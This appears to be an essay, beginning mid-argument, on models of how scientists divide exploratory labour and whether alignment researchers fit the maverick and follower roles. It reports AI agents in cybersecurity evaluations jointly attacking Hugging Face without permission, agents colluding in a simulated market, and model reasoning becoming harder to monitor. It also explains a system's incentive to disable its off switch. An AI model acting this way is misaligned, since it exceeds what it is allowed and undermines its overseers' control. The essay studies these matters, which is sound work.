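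Using only two dimensions is a bigger simplification. Weisberg says a realistic landscape would have hundreds. He suggests that each axis could combine several aspects of an approach or, more plausibly, that the map is a slice through a much larger space. On a slice, everything that the two axes don't represent stays fixed. A summit on the slice may therefore not be a summit in the full space, because a scientist who changed a fixed aspect might climb higher.

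Extra dimensions also make undirected search much harder. A region that spans 45% of each axis covers about a fifth of a two-dimensional map, the same share as Weisberg and Muldoon's hills, but only about 0.03% of a ten-dimensional one. Agents that walk at random or in straight lines find the hills easily in two dimensions but would rarely find such a region in ten.

If the landscape had ten dimensions instead of two, the number of neighboring patches would grow from 8 to 3<sup>10</sup> − 1, or 59,048. A maverick would almost never run out of untried neighbors and would seldom come across patches that others had visited, so deliberately avoiding those patches would make little difference. Information about where the good regions are would be far more valuable. This is a reason to doubt that the original comparison between mavericks and controls would carry over to a realistic landscape, even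 with the code corrected.

Pöyhönen defends the simple map because a modeler can change its shape and see what happens more easily than with an NK landscape. That makes the map useful for studying the effect of changes such as adding dead ends, although it doesn't make the search times realistic.

### Approaches nobody has thought of

Every patch on the map exists from the start. Weisberg considers it an advantage of landscape models that the set of projects can change during the search, whereas Kitcher's and Strevens's models fix it in advance. In the simulations, however, the only thing that changes is which patches the agents have visited. An agent doesn't know how good an untried patch is, but it never has to come up with one, because its possible next steps are already on the grid.

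One could defend the fixed landscape by saying that it includes every possible approach, even those nobody has conceived, and that only the modeler sees all of it. This works well enough for small variations, such as studying another age group, but less well for approaches that require a new instrument or concept. Before brain scanners existed, even the most adventurous psychologist could not have chosen to use one.

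This simplification understates how much time mavericks need, because having a new idea takes them no longer than reading about an old one. Pöyhönen's delay for entering a new patch partly corrects this, but the agent still knows where the new patch is. The simplification also affects how modelers score a community, because nobody could calculate epistemic progress for a real topic when some of the significant approaches have yet to be invented.

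### What can an idealized model show?

Even the modelers don't claim that these maps portray real fields accurately, but they disagree about what we can still learn from them. Pesonen (2024), in *Highly idealized models of scientific inquiry as conceptual systems*, distinguishes between interpreting the simulations as virtual experiments, which predict what a scientific community would do, and as formalized thought experiments, which help us work out what follows from a set of assumptions. The simplifications above are a much bigger problem for predictions than for thought experiments.

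At the least, a model can show how something could happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that simulations can show that certain features of individual inquiry are enough to produce a community-wide pattern. This is enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as that learning from colleagues always helps, because one coherent model in which it doesn't is a counterexample, however artificial the model is. A recommendation to hire more mavericks needs much more support, because it assumes that real research resembles the model's landscape in the relevant ways.

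Frey and Šešelja (2018), in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models of Scientific Inquiry?*, argue that reading the models as showing only what is possible doesn't make them more valuable. This criticism is fair when nobody doubted the possibility, and few people would have denied that an adventurous scientist *might* help her colleagues.

Aydinonat and colleagues think such models could provide evidence for historical and philosophical hypotheses if modelers tested their robustness, that is, whether a result survives when the assumptions change. For example, Kevin Zollman found in his bandit models that scientists who communicate less can be more likely to reach the truth. According to Aydinonat and colleagues, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor have since questioned how general this result is, because the effect appears only when the two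 options are almost equally good.

In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (2011), Muldoon and Weisberg applied a similar test to Kitcher's and Strevens's earlier equations. According to Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, Muldoon and Weisberg found that the scientists in these models no longer divide themselves among projects in the best way once they lack perfect information about each other and about each project's prospects. When others tested their own landscape model, small changes to the followers' rule or to the time needed for a new approach also altered its conclusions.

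But robustness tests can't make up for assumptions that are all unrealistic. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto quote this point from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Aki Lehtinen, and conclude that modelers also need more credible rules. Weisberg's tests with different hills, for instance, don't show what would happen in a hundred dimensions.

Aydinonat and colleagues treat a model as one step in an argument, so how realistic it has to be depends on what the argument is meant to establish. They object to judging each model by how closely it resembles real science, and recommend evaluating the landscape models as a family. One model may show that a result disappears when exploring takes longer, and another that it changes when scientists can see farther. On this view, a fragile result is useful because it reveals which assumption matters. A simulation also improves on an ordinary thought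 experiment because readers can check what follows from its premises without relying on intuition.

This is a good account of what philosophers have learned from the debate, but it works best when modelers change one assumption at a time, and they often haven't. Thoma's and Pöyhönen's models, for example, give different results for how much diversity helps on smooth landscapes, but they also differ in their search rules, how far agents can move, the score, and whether approaches run out. Nobody can tell from the published results how much each difference contributes. Aydinonat and colleagues acknowledge that this family of models was not developed through systematic testing and that it supports no single overall conclusion about diversity.

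They also call it "quite premature" to base science policy on toy models of this kind. The philosopher Michael Thicke thinks most formal models of science establish very little plausibility, because their resemblance to real communities is "often a very distant sort of similarity". Alexander and colleagues doubt that landscape models can ever show that diversity benefits science, because their results depend so much on the shape of a landscape that nobody can observe. That may be too pessimistic, since Harnagel's use of publication data shows that modelers can replace at least some arbitrary settings with measured ones.

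Sociologists were comparing simulations of science with data before philosophers took up the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1997 model that Nigel Gilbert built to reproduce known regularities, such as how fast the number of publications grows and how citations are distributed among papers. Philosophers mostly followed a more abstract tradition. Šešelja, in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, classifies most of their models as theoretical abstractions rather than models of a particular case or type of case, and sees their role as mainly exploratory.

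A landscape model that reproduced Gilbert's regularities would be more credible, but it could still be wrong about how scientists search, because very different search rules can produce the same distribution of citations. To choose between them, a modeler would also need records of how individual researchers move from one project to the next.

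## Do real researchers and AI research agents search as the models assume?

Real researchers search only partly as the models assume. Scientists mostly work on combinations of ideas that others have already tried, and people in experiments copy successful solutions much as simulated agents do. But people search differently when their team, rewards or information changes, whereas a simulated maverick or follower keeps the same rule throughout. Only AI research agents can be directly assigned to be mavericks or followers, and in a population of about ten thousand agents, the work still converged on a single topic.

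### How often do scientists try something new?

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013; final journal version 2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, built a network of chemicals from 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. A link joins two chemicals once the US National Library of Medicine has tagged the same article with both. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links. It records which combinations scientists have tried, but it isn't a landscape because it has no heights.

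An article can repeat a known link, add a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical that nobody has studied, which Foster and colleagues call a jump. Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links in published work were repeats, 12.4% were new and 1.8% were jumps. These shares hardly changed, although untried links outnumbered known ones by 22 to 1 in 1983 and 188 to 1 in 2008.

Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists increasingly neglect new opportunities. This is plausible, but a steady share is weak evidence for it. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of chemicals, and 181,078 chemicals make over 16 billion pairs, most of which are probably not worth studying. The measure also misses other kinds of originality. For example, a psychiatrist's study of two familiar drugs with a new brain scanner would count only as repeating a link.

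Novel work earned more citations. Over three years, papers that only repeated known links received 8.38 citations on average, those with a new link received 11.00, and those with a new chemical 12.90. But a scientist choosing a project also has to consider the chance that it will fail:

expected citations = chance of publication × average citations if published

If 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper, projects with a new link need a 69% success rate to earn as many citations on average, and jumps need 58%. Foster and colleagues think that risky projects succeed less often than this, so repeating earns more citations on average. They can't check, because a database of publications doesn't record failed projects. If they are wrong about the failure rate, cautious scientists are passing up citations.

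Some scientists may instead take risks in the hope of fame. Foster and colleagues found more jumps than usual in 241,176 articles by winners of 137 prizes. They leave open whether the winners were bolder than their colleagues, had better judgment, or were luckier.

A companion study compared thousands of search strategies. According to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015), the most efficient strategies took more risks as a field matured, while real scientists took fewer. This fits the models in which approaches run out.

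Scientists also tend to search close to existing work. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that researchers combined facts into new discoveries faster when the facts were already close together in the citation network. In *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, He and Zhang (2009) found that over three decades yeast biologists preferred familiar subjects to new ones. Both results fit short steps on a landscape better than jumps across it, although distance in the citation network is only a rough guide to how hard it is to change approach.

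None of this shows that scientists divide into types such as mavericks and followers. The published record would look the same whether every scientist repeated known links six times out of seven, or six-sevenths of scientists always repeated them and the rest never did.

### Do small teams explore more than large ones?

Team size can help to separate these possibilities, because the same scientist often works in teams of different sizes. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. (*Nature* published a later version in 2019.) They used the *disruption index*, which is high when later papers cite a work without citing the sources it drew on:

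D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that the work has displaced its predecessors. A score of −1 means that later researchers always cite the work along with its predecessors, as a development of earlier ideas.

As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Nearly two-thirds of the effect of team size remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and controlled for each paper's subject. These figures suggest that working in a larger team makes a scientist's work less disruptive, regardless of who the scientist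 is.

The main weakness is the index. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that it penalizes long reference lists, and that larger teams write longer ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven later papers cite a work but none of its references, three cite both, and ten cite only the references. The score is (7 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.2. If the work had also cited a popular methods paper, and that paper was cited by two of the seven and by 80 other papers that don't cite the work, the score would be (5 − 5) ÷ 100 = 0 for the same research.

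Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of solo authors. Disruption then rose with team size, but the deletion may have produced some of the reversal. If a paper keeps only ten of its thirty references, later papers that cite it together with one of the deleted twenty may seem to cite it alone. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes more than the length of the list.

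They also devised a measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The measure also identifies prize-winning papers much better than the original index does.

Wu's group replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026), arguing that the new measure makes almost every important paper look disruptive. One example is a Nobel-winning 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, a state of matter that forms in extremely cold gases. The paper extended another group's discovery from rubidium to sodium. The original index gives it −0.55, which seems right for a development of earlier work, but the new measure gives it +0.61. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the original index, 106 have positive scores on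 the new measure.

When the new measure compares a paper with one of its references, the paper scores below zero only if more than half of the papers that cite it also cite that reference. This requires the reference to have more than half as many citations as the paper, and few references of a highly cited paper have that many. The measure therefore favors highly cited papers, which may be why it identifies prize winners so well. Larger teams' papers also receive somewhat more citations, which could explain part of their advantage.

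Lin and colleagues then compared papers with equal numbers of references. Papers by larger teams were still more likely to be among the 5% that score lowest on the original index. This is a cleaner test than deleting references, but it covers only the developmental end of the scale. The same group's earlier defense, *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025), warned that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive. That can't explain Huang and Xie's reversal, which appeared when citations were counted for up to 30 years.

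The two groups even disagree about whether the original index falls as reference lists get longer, although both use the same database. Until they settle this, the claim that small teams disrupt science depends too much on the choice of measure to support a theory of how scientists search.

Wu and colleagues also found, without relying on the index, that small teams cited older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes. This is closer to what separates mavericks from followers in the models, because it concerns where a team looks for ideas rather than how others later cite its results.

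### AI tools and crowded topics

A tool that many scientists adopt can lead them to the same topics. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* accepted for publication, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model trained to recognize papers that used AI methods found 310,957 of them. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

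To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics are close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other. AI users seem to gather where data is plentiful, and Hao and colleagues call the result "collective hill-climbing", in which everyone climbs the same popular mountain by the same route.

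This resembles the herding in Pöyhönen's model, but the evidence for it is indirect. Hao and colleagues compared papers that used AI with other papers from the same fields, which doesn't show how science would look without AI. If AI users add to a field without drawing people away from other topics, the field's overall range of topics doesn't shrink. AI papers may also appear closer together partly because their abstracts share technical vocabulary. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, which could explain some of the career benefits. The benefits persisted among scientists with similar early careers, but Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Most of their data also predates large language models.

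*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) links AI use to more novel research and more citations, with large differences between ways of using AI. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because each paper can combine ideas that nobody has combined before while the papers as a group crowd into a few areas.

AI papers also had smaller teams, by 1.33 people on average, yet they covered less ground. This is the opposite of what we would expect if small teams were inherently more exploratory.

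### What people do in search experiments

Publication records show what scientists did but not what they knew at the time. In an experiment, researchers can control what people know. In *Collaborative learning in networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) ran 256 online experiments in which groups of 16 people searched for the best payoff and shared their results through a network. On average, they did better than people who searched independently. Wu's simulations of copying did not include a comparison with independent searchers.

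Mason and Watts also compared eight networks, and those that spread information fast did best. This conflicts with Lazer and Friedman's simulation, in which fast networks did better early but worse in the long run.

In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) got the opposite result with a different task. They gave 180 data scientists problems such as predicting a company's weekly sales. Each person chose which of 14 variables to include in a statistical model, which allowed 16,384 combinations. In each of 15 rounds, participants could change one variable or copy someone else's whole model. In half of the groups, participants saw the group's four best models, while in the others each person saw only the models of four neighbors.

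After the first round, the fast-sharing groups had much better models on average, because 64% of their members had copied the best one available. By the end, the slow-sharing groups were ahead in all eight paired trials, both on average and in the best model found. Four of them found the best possible model, which no fast-sharing group did.

People in both kinds of group chose to explore equally often, but the slow-sharing groups tried 36% more distinct models because their members explored from different starting points. An observer who saw only the models might have concluded that these groups contained more mavericks.

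This supports Lazer and Friedman's account of what happens *if* people search in small steps and copy only improvements. It is weaker evidence that people naturally search that way, because the software enforced it. Participants could change only one variable at a time, and the program undid any change that made the model worse. The trials were also few, and all but one had only ten people per group.

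The shape of the landscape may explain some of the conflict. Mason and Watts used a two-dimensional map, while Brackbill and Centola's variables interacted, as the parts of an approach do on an NK landscape. In an earlier experiment, Mason, Jones and Goldstone had people guess numbers (*Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, 2005). With a single peak, groups were fastest when everyone saw everyone else's guesses. With several peaks, they did better in a "small-world" network, in which most links are local and a few reach across the group.

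Barkoczi and Galesic's *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) showed that either fast or slow networks can perform better, depending on how their members learn from each other. Sharing less is therefore not a safe general rule, even for difficult problems.

These habits are more complicated than the followers' rule. In *Social Learning Strategies in a Networked Group*, participants considered how well a solution had scored, how popular its parts were and how similar it was to their own. When the experimenters hid other people's scores, participants stopped favoring popular and similar solutions and explored more widely and randomly, but less effectively. The same sort of person could thus look like a follower when scores were visible and somewhat like a maverick when they were hidden.

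*Learning along with others* describes experiments in which people formed bandwagons and covered the possible solutions poorly, as the simulations would predict. But people who imitated performed well, and so did people in groups with many imitators. Followers in these experiments were more useful than those in Weisberg and Muldoon's model, probably because they improved on what they copied.

Participants could copy a colleague's solution immediately, without learning a new method, so the experiments may exaggerate how quickly real researchers converge.

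### Can an operator assign the roles?

Someone running AI research agents can try to decide how many of them will be mavericks, while a science funder can't decide this for its scientists. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes about ten thousand agents that share one computing budget. A few hundred are principal investigators, which lead the others and each have a lasting identity and a role. Mavericks propose high-risk work, followers extend work that has already shown results, and skeptics try to replicate or refute others' findings. A separate setting controls how far each agent may stray from its lab's subject.

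Agents acting as principal investigators compete for grants, and nobody tells them what to study. A human announces a call with a budget, the agents decide whether to apply, and three AI judges score every proposal, one for method, one for value and one for boldness. Over several calls, the labs submitted about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants.

The first calls were for better methods of pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. The labs converged on one idea, growing a large model from a smaller one that had already been trained. One lab claimed that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computing, but not all the other labs that tested the claim agreed.

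The mavericks did not prevent this convergence, but the calls may have contributed to it. The human wrote each new call in response to the labs' papers, so the calls narrowed as the work did. When a later call named no direction, some labs chose unrelated topics. Concentrating on a promising result can also be sensible, especially when the labs test it independently.

The boldness judge gave scores about 12 points lower, out of 100, than the other two judges. Asaria and colleagues say that either bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh, and they haven't yet tested which. If bold proposals were scarce, calling an agent a maverick may do little to make it act like one. In a simulation like Weisberg and Muldoon's, a rule makes mavericks avoid visited patches, but a language model has to work out for itself what an unusual proposal would be.

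Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their society with agents that lack these institutions, or reported what happens when the share of mavericks changes. They introduce the maverick role by saying that mavericks drive much of the progress in simulations of science, but this claim is much weaker once errors in those simulations' code are corrected.

AI agents may need more help to spread out than people do. Asaria and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models, or roughly 200, were not duplicates, although newer models may do better. Human scientists have different training, equipment and interests, so their ideas differ even when they ignore each other, whereas copies of one model can all produce the same idea without communicating. Slowing down the spread of results, which helped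 Brackbill and Centola's data scientists, would not reduce this kind of duplication, but showing the agents what others have already proposed might.

Some evidence suggests that institutions help. In a 2025 study that Asaria and colleagues cite, 16 agents with principal investigators, review panels and reputations produced better and more novel findings than independent agents with the same budget. The comparison doesn't show which of these institutions made the difference.

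Another study they cite suggests that enforced rules may work better than instructions. Written instructions alone did not reliably stop AI agents from colluding in a simulated market, but an enforced system of rules reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Preventing collusion is a different problem from producing varied research, so this result is only a reason to test rewards for novelty alongside maverick roles.

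### Are "maverick" and "follower" types of person?

The evidence mostly suggests that research strategies are responses to incentives and information. The experiment with hidden payoffs is the clearest case, because people searched differently when the experimenters changed only what they let them see. For incentives, Asaria and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, in which long-term funding that tolerated failure produced more novel work in the life sciences.

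Wu and colleagues' comparison of scientists with themselves supports the same conclusion, as does their finding that small teams with government grants developed existing ideas as much as large teams did. They suggest this may be because reviewers prefer safe projects, applicants write proposals to suit reviewers, or teams feel bound to do what they promised. Both results use the disputed index, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment.

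A group can also divide its labor without anyone assigning roles or designing its members to be different. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations began working together, without permission, to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Asaria and colleagues describe how one agent became a key assigner of tasks within days, and how the population invented roles such as recruiter. These roles were different from the maverick and follower roles in epistemic landscape models.

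Temperament probably still matters. About a third of the effect of team size in Wu and colleagues' data appeared only in comparisons between different scientists, and some people may enjoy risk more than others. Responses can also become fixed over time. A scientist who chose a popular method because it won grants may keep using it ten years later because it is the only one she knows well. Experiments that last 15 rounds can't detect this. Detecting it would require a study that followed the same scientists as their funding or job security changed.

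If scientists become mavericks or followers largely in response to their working conditions, a funder's rules would change the share of mavericks, which a modeler may treat as fixed. A funder that recruits adventurous scientists and then judges them by their yearly output may soon have fewer mavericks than it hired. A funder that offers longer grants may get more exploration from the scientists it already has, as in Devezer and colleagues' simulation, where everyone explored occasionally.

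## Are independent alignment researchers mavericks and lab teams followers?

The maverick and follower labels mostly don't fit. Independent researchers and lab teams work on largely the same approaches, and both people and ideas move between them. The analogy works better for rare approaches, because nearly everyone who pursues one does so outside the labs.

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. *Lab teams* work at companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Independent researchers* work elsewhere, usually on grants or in a small nonprofit. "Maverick" and "follower" describe how someone chooses approaches, not who employs them, so testing the analogy means looking at what researchers work on and how they came to it.

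### Who works on alignment

In September 2025, organizations known for AI safety had the equivalent of about 600 full-time technical staff, up from about 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so people worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The technical workforce had been growing by 21% a year and at that rate would reach around 750 by the autumn of 2026. These rough figures leave out academics who do similar research under another name, and some of the estimates for individual organizations are too low.

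Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta accounted for only about 90 of the 600. That is probably an underestimate, since the 40 people counted at Anthropic were all listed under interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and the company does other safety research too. But even if the labs had three times as many people, most of the field would be outside them.

Independents cluster in a few areas instead of scattering over approaches that the labs neglect, as mavericks would. Interpretability had about 120 people, two-thirds of them outside the labs. Another 100 worked at METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which test models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs, had only eight. Adding the handful of people on other theoretical approaches brings the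 total to about 14, fewer than 3% of those outside the labs. The large "miscellaneous" category surely includes some unusual work, so the true share is higher, but it would have to be many times higher for the typical independent to be a maverick.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third annual edition, sorts the field by research agenda instead of by employer. Its compilers say they aren't specialists in most of the work and spent about two hours on each entry, so it is a rough guide. The review's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six to the problem of building a system that doesn't resist shutdown or modification. Researchers with very different employers often share an agenda. The names in the review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google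 DeepMind and the philosopher David Chalmers.

### Who pays for it

Independent researchers are free of an employer's product plans, but most of them depend on a few funders. The largest by far, according to *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026), is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Douglas also expects a lot of new money from Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation. If it arrives, more of the people outside the labs will be funded by money that came from the labs' success.

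Government funding is growing too. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million to researchers in any discipline. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the fund at £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries. Griffin (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions. About one in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was around £450,000. The winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists, who are more likely than machine learning researchers to bring methods the labs haven't tried.

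Newcomers usually enter through small personal grants or training programs. The best-known program, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs each participant with an experienced mentor for several months. Apprenticeship is a sensible way to learn, but it starts newcomers on their mentor's patch of the landscape, and Douglas's impression is that applicants place "a huge premium" on a mentor who works at a frontier lab. Some reportedly apply to safety fellowships mainly as a fast track to a lab job. These applicants have good reason to pick a topic that a lab already cares about.

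### Activation steering: from outside to inside

Activation steering fits the analogy best. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. To steer the model, a researcher runs it on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one list from the other. The difference is a steering vector. The researcher then adds it to the activations while the model works on a new prompt:

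h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's activations on the new prompt, h₊ and h₋ are its activations on the two contrasting prompts, and c sets the size of the change. With a suitable c, a model that would have completed an angry sentence writes something affectionate instead. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025) classes this as a way of altering a model's behavior without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

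Alexander Turner and a group of collaborators, several of them connected with MATS, brought the method into alignment research. In March 2023 they reported that subtracting a vector could make a small maze-solving network ignore the cheese it had learned to seek. Two months later they did much the same with the language model GPT-2-XL. Nobody at a frontier lab had made this a safety method, but related work existed. Engineers at Uber had pushed a language model's activations towards chosen topics in 2019, and Nishant Subramani, Nivedita Suresh and Matthew Peters had published a paper on "steering vectors" in 2022. Turner's group simplified the search for vectors by running the model twice and subtracting one set of activations from the other, instead of using a separate optimization as Subramani's team had.

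The labs then adopted steering, partly through the researchers involved. In December 2023 Nina Rimsky, a former MATS scholar, published a more reliable version that averaged over many pairs of prompts. Turner and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic were co-authors. Rimsky later joined Anthropic, and Turner joined Google DeepMind. By September 2025 Anthropic was using steering in its safety checks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, to see whether the model behaved worse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test.

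So outsiders went first and lab teams followed. But Turner's group had a good result on mazes and took a short step from there to language models, as a control would. It doesn't seem to have chosen the approach because nobody was working on it. If we know only the order of events, we can mistake an early group for a maverick.

### Sparse autoencoders: who followed whom?

Sparse autoencoders have a reputation as a lab method that independents copied. The history is more tangled. The method addresses a basic obstacle in interpretability, which is that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In September 2022, Anthropic researchers argued in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks do this because they store more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting the activations as a combination of a few "features"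 chosen from a very large set. Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the original activations x. The second adds up how strongly each feature is switched on, so it discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between the two.

Anthropic had named this general family of methods as a possible solution in its paper. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the London startup Conjecture, published the first encouraging test in December 2022, using artificial data for which they knew the right answer. In September 2023 Sharkey and four others, led by Hoagy Cunningham and working outside the frontier labs, showed that sparse autoencoders found understandable features in small language models. Anthropic published a longer study with the same main finding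 about three weeks later, so the two groups had evidently been pursuing the same approach at the same time.

After that, the labs led because they had more computing power. In 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Few independents could have afforded either. Google DeepMind then released hundreds of trained sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, which made the method affordable without a lab's budget. Many newcomers started with these, so a good number of independents were followers at this stage.

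A lab team was also among the first to back away from sparse autoencoders. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers reported that the method did worse than a much simpler classifier at recognizing harmful requests of an unfamiliar kind, and they cut back their work on it. They moved towards what the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety calls pragmatic interpretability, which applies light tools such as steering to specific safety problems and gives up on reverse-engineering the whole model. A maverick would have left because the approach was crowded, but these researchers left after a disappointing result, so I wouldn't call their move maverick behavior.

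### Two approaches with few takers

Research on corrigibility is a better place to look for mavericks. A corrigible system lets its developers correct it or shut it down. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, most of whom worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, set out the problem of building such a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system's expected score is 10 if it keeps running and 2 if someone presses its off switch. It gains 8 by disabling the switch. One proposed remedy adds 8 points to the score for shutting down, so that both outcomes score 10. But then the system has no reason to keep the switch working, or to build one into any new system it creates. The paper did not find a full solution.

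Ten years later, there were six agendas for the problem, and MIRI had left technical research for advocacy. The people still working on it seem to fit the definition of a maverick, or at least aren't deterred by how few others do. Their isolation doesn't show that the approach is good, since others may have neglected a high peak or may have seen ten years of slow progress and reasonably decided to work on something else.

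Scientist AI is a newer example with far more money. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, wants to build AI that has no goals and only tries to understand the world. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposes using such systems to monitor and restrain AI agents, which do pursue goals. This approach deliberately departs from that of the leading labs, which are building ever more capable agents. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to pursue it. LawZero had about ten people in September 2025 and later won one of the Alignment Project's first grants. By October 2026, Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million, according to Bengio (2026), *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

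Critics doubt that the design is as technically sound as it appears. They also worry that it will arrive too late, because frontier models are advancing quickly and are expensive to match. Whether or not the critics are right, few independent researchers could repeat what Bengio has done, because he could leave mainstream research and still raise money on the reputation he had earned there.

### An attempt to produce mavericks

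In 2022 Adam Shimi ran Refine, a three-month paid fellowship at Conjecture in London for people who wanted to develop their own ideas about alignment. Other programs taught newcomers by apprenticeship, but Shimi thought the field needed more people working on the problem in more varied ways.

Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* describes what kept such people out. Some wrongly believed that they had to master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Those who started anyway got almost no feedback, because it came mainly from asking other researchers, and newcomers usually didn't know any. A simulated maverick learns the value of a new patch on arrival, but a person with a new idea about alignment may wait months to hear whether it makes sense, and often the only way to judge it is to ask an experienced colleague.

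Refine ran for only one cohort. In Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine*, Shimi explains that fully pursuing the program's goal would have taken more effort, and that MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and seemed open to some of Refine's ideas. This was an odd end for a program founded as an alternative to apprenticeship, though Shimi later said MATS and another fellowship, PIBBSS, had filled much of the gap.

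It may still be possible to train people to be mavericks. Another researcher thought Shimi had judged the program too severely by counting only new directions, since these are rare even when everything goes right, and successes are more often variations on existing ideas. Three months is also very short, and one small cohort with no comparison group can't settle whether the method works. Others have since tried again. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes an intensive retreat devoted to "frame-finding", or looking for new ways to think about the alignment problem.

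### What independence gives, and what it costs

The main argument for working outside a lab is that a company's interests limit what its safety staff can do. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety", because falling behind would hurt the company too much. Benton's argument is about the amount of safety work, but competition probably also affects which kinds get done. A company has more reason to support an approach that makes its next model easier to sell than one that would delay it.

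Lab employees may also have to be careful about what they say, and to whom. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on safety at OpenAI until it fired them in October 2026. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they write that communications about the firing had left former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information, and that safety concerns had nothing to do with it.

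The same letter contains some of the best evidence for the other side. Korbak had helped find out why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. An outsider could hardly have done that without access to details of the models' training. Korbak was also METR's technical contact when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, so even an independent investigation relied on an insider.

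Outsiders face pressures too. A nonprofit must in effect convince one large funder, which favors recognized credentials and projects that people already agree are promising. A company selling safety tools tends to end up selling security software, because that is what investors will fund. When independents build useful tools, a lab may soon offer the same thing. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, gained essentially the same function as one developer's program for managing several coding agents.

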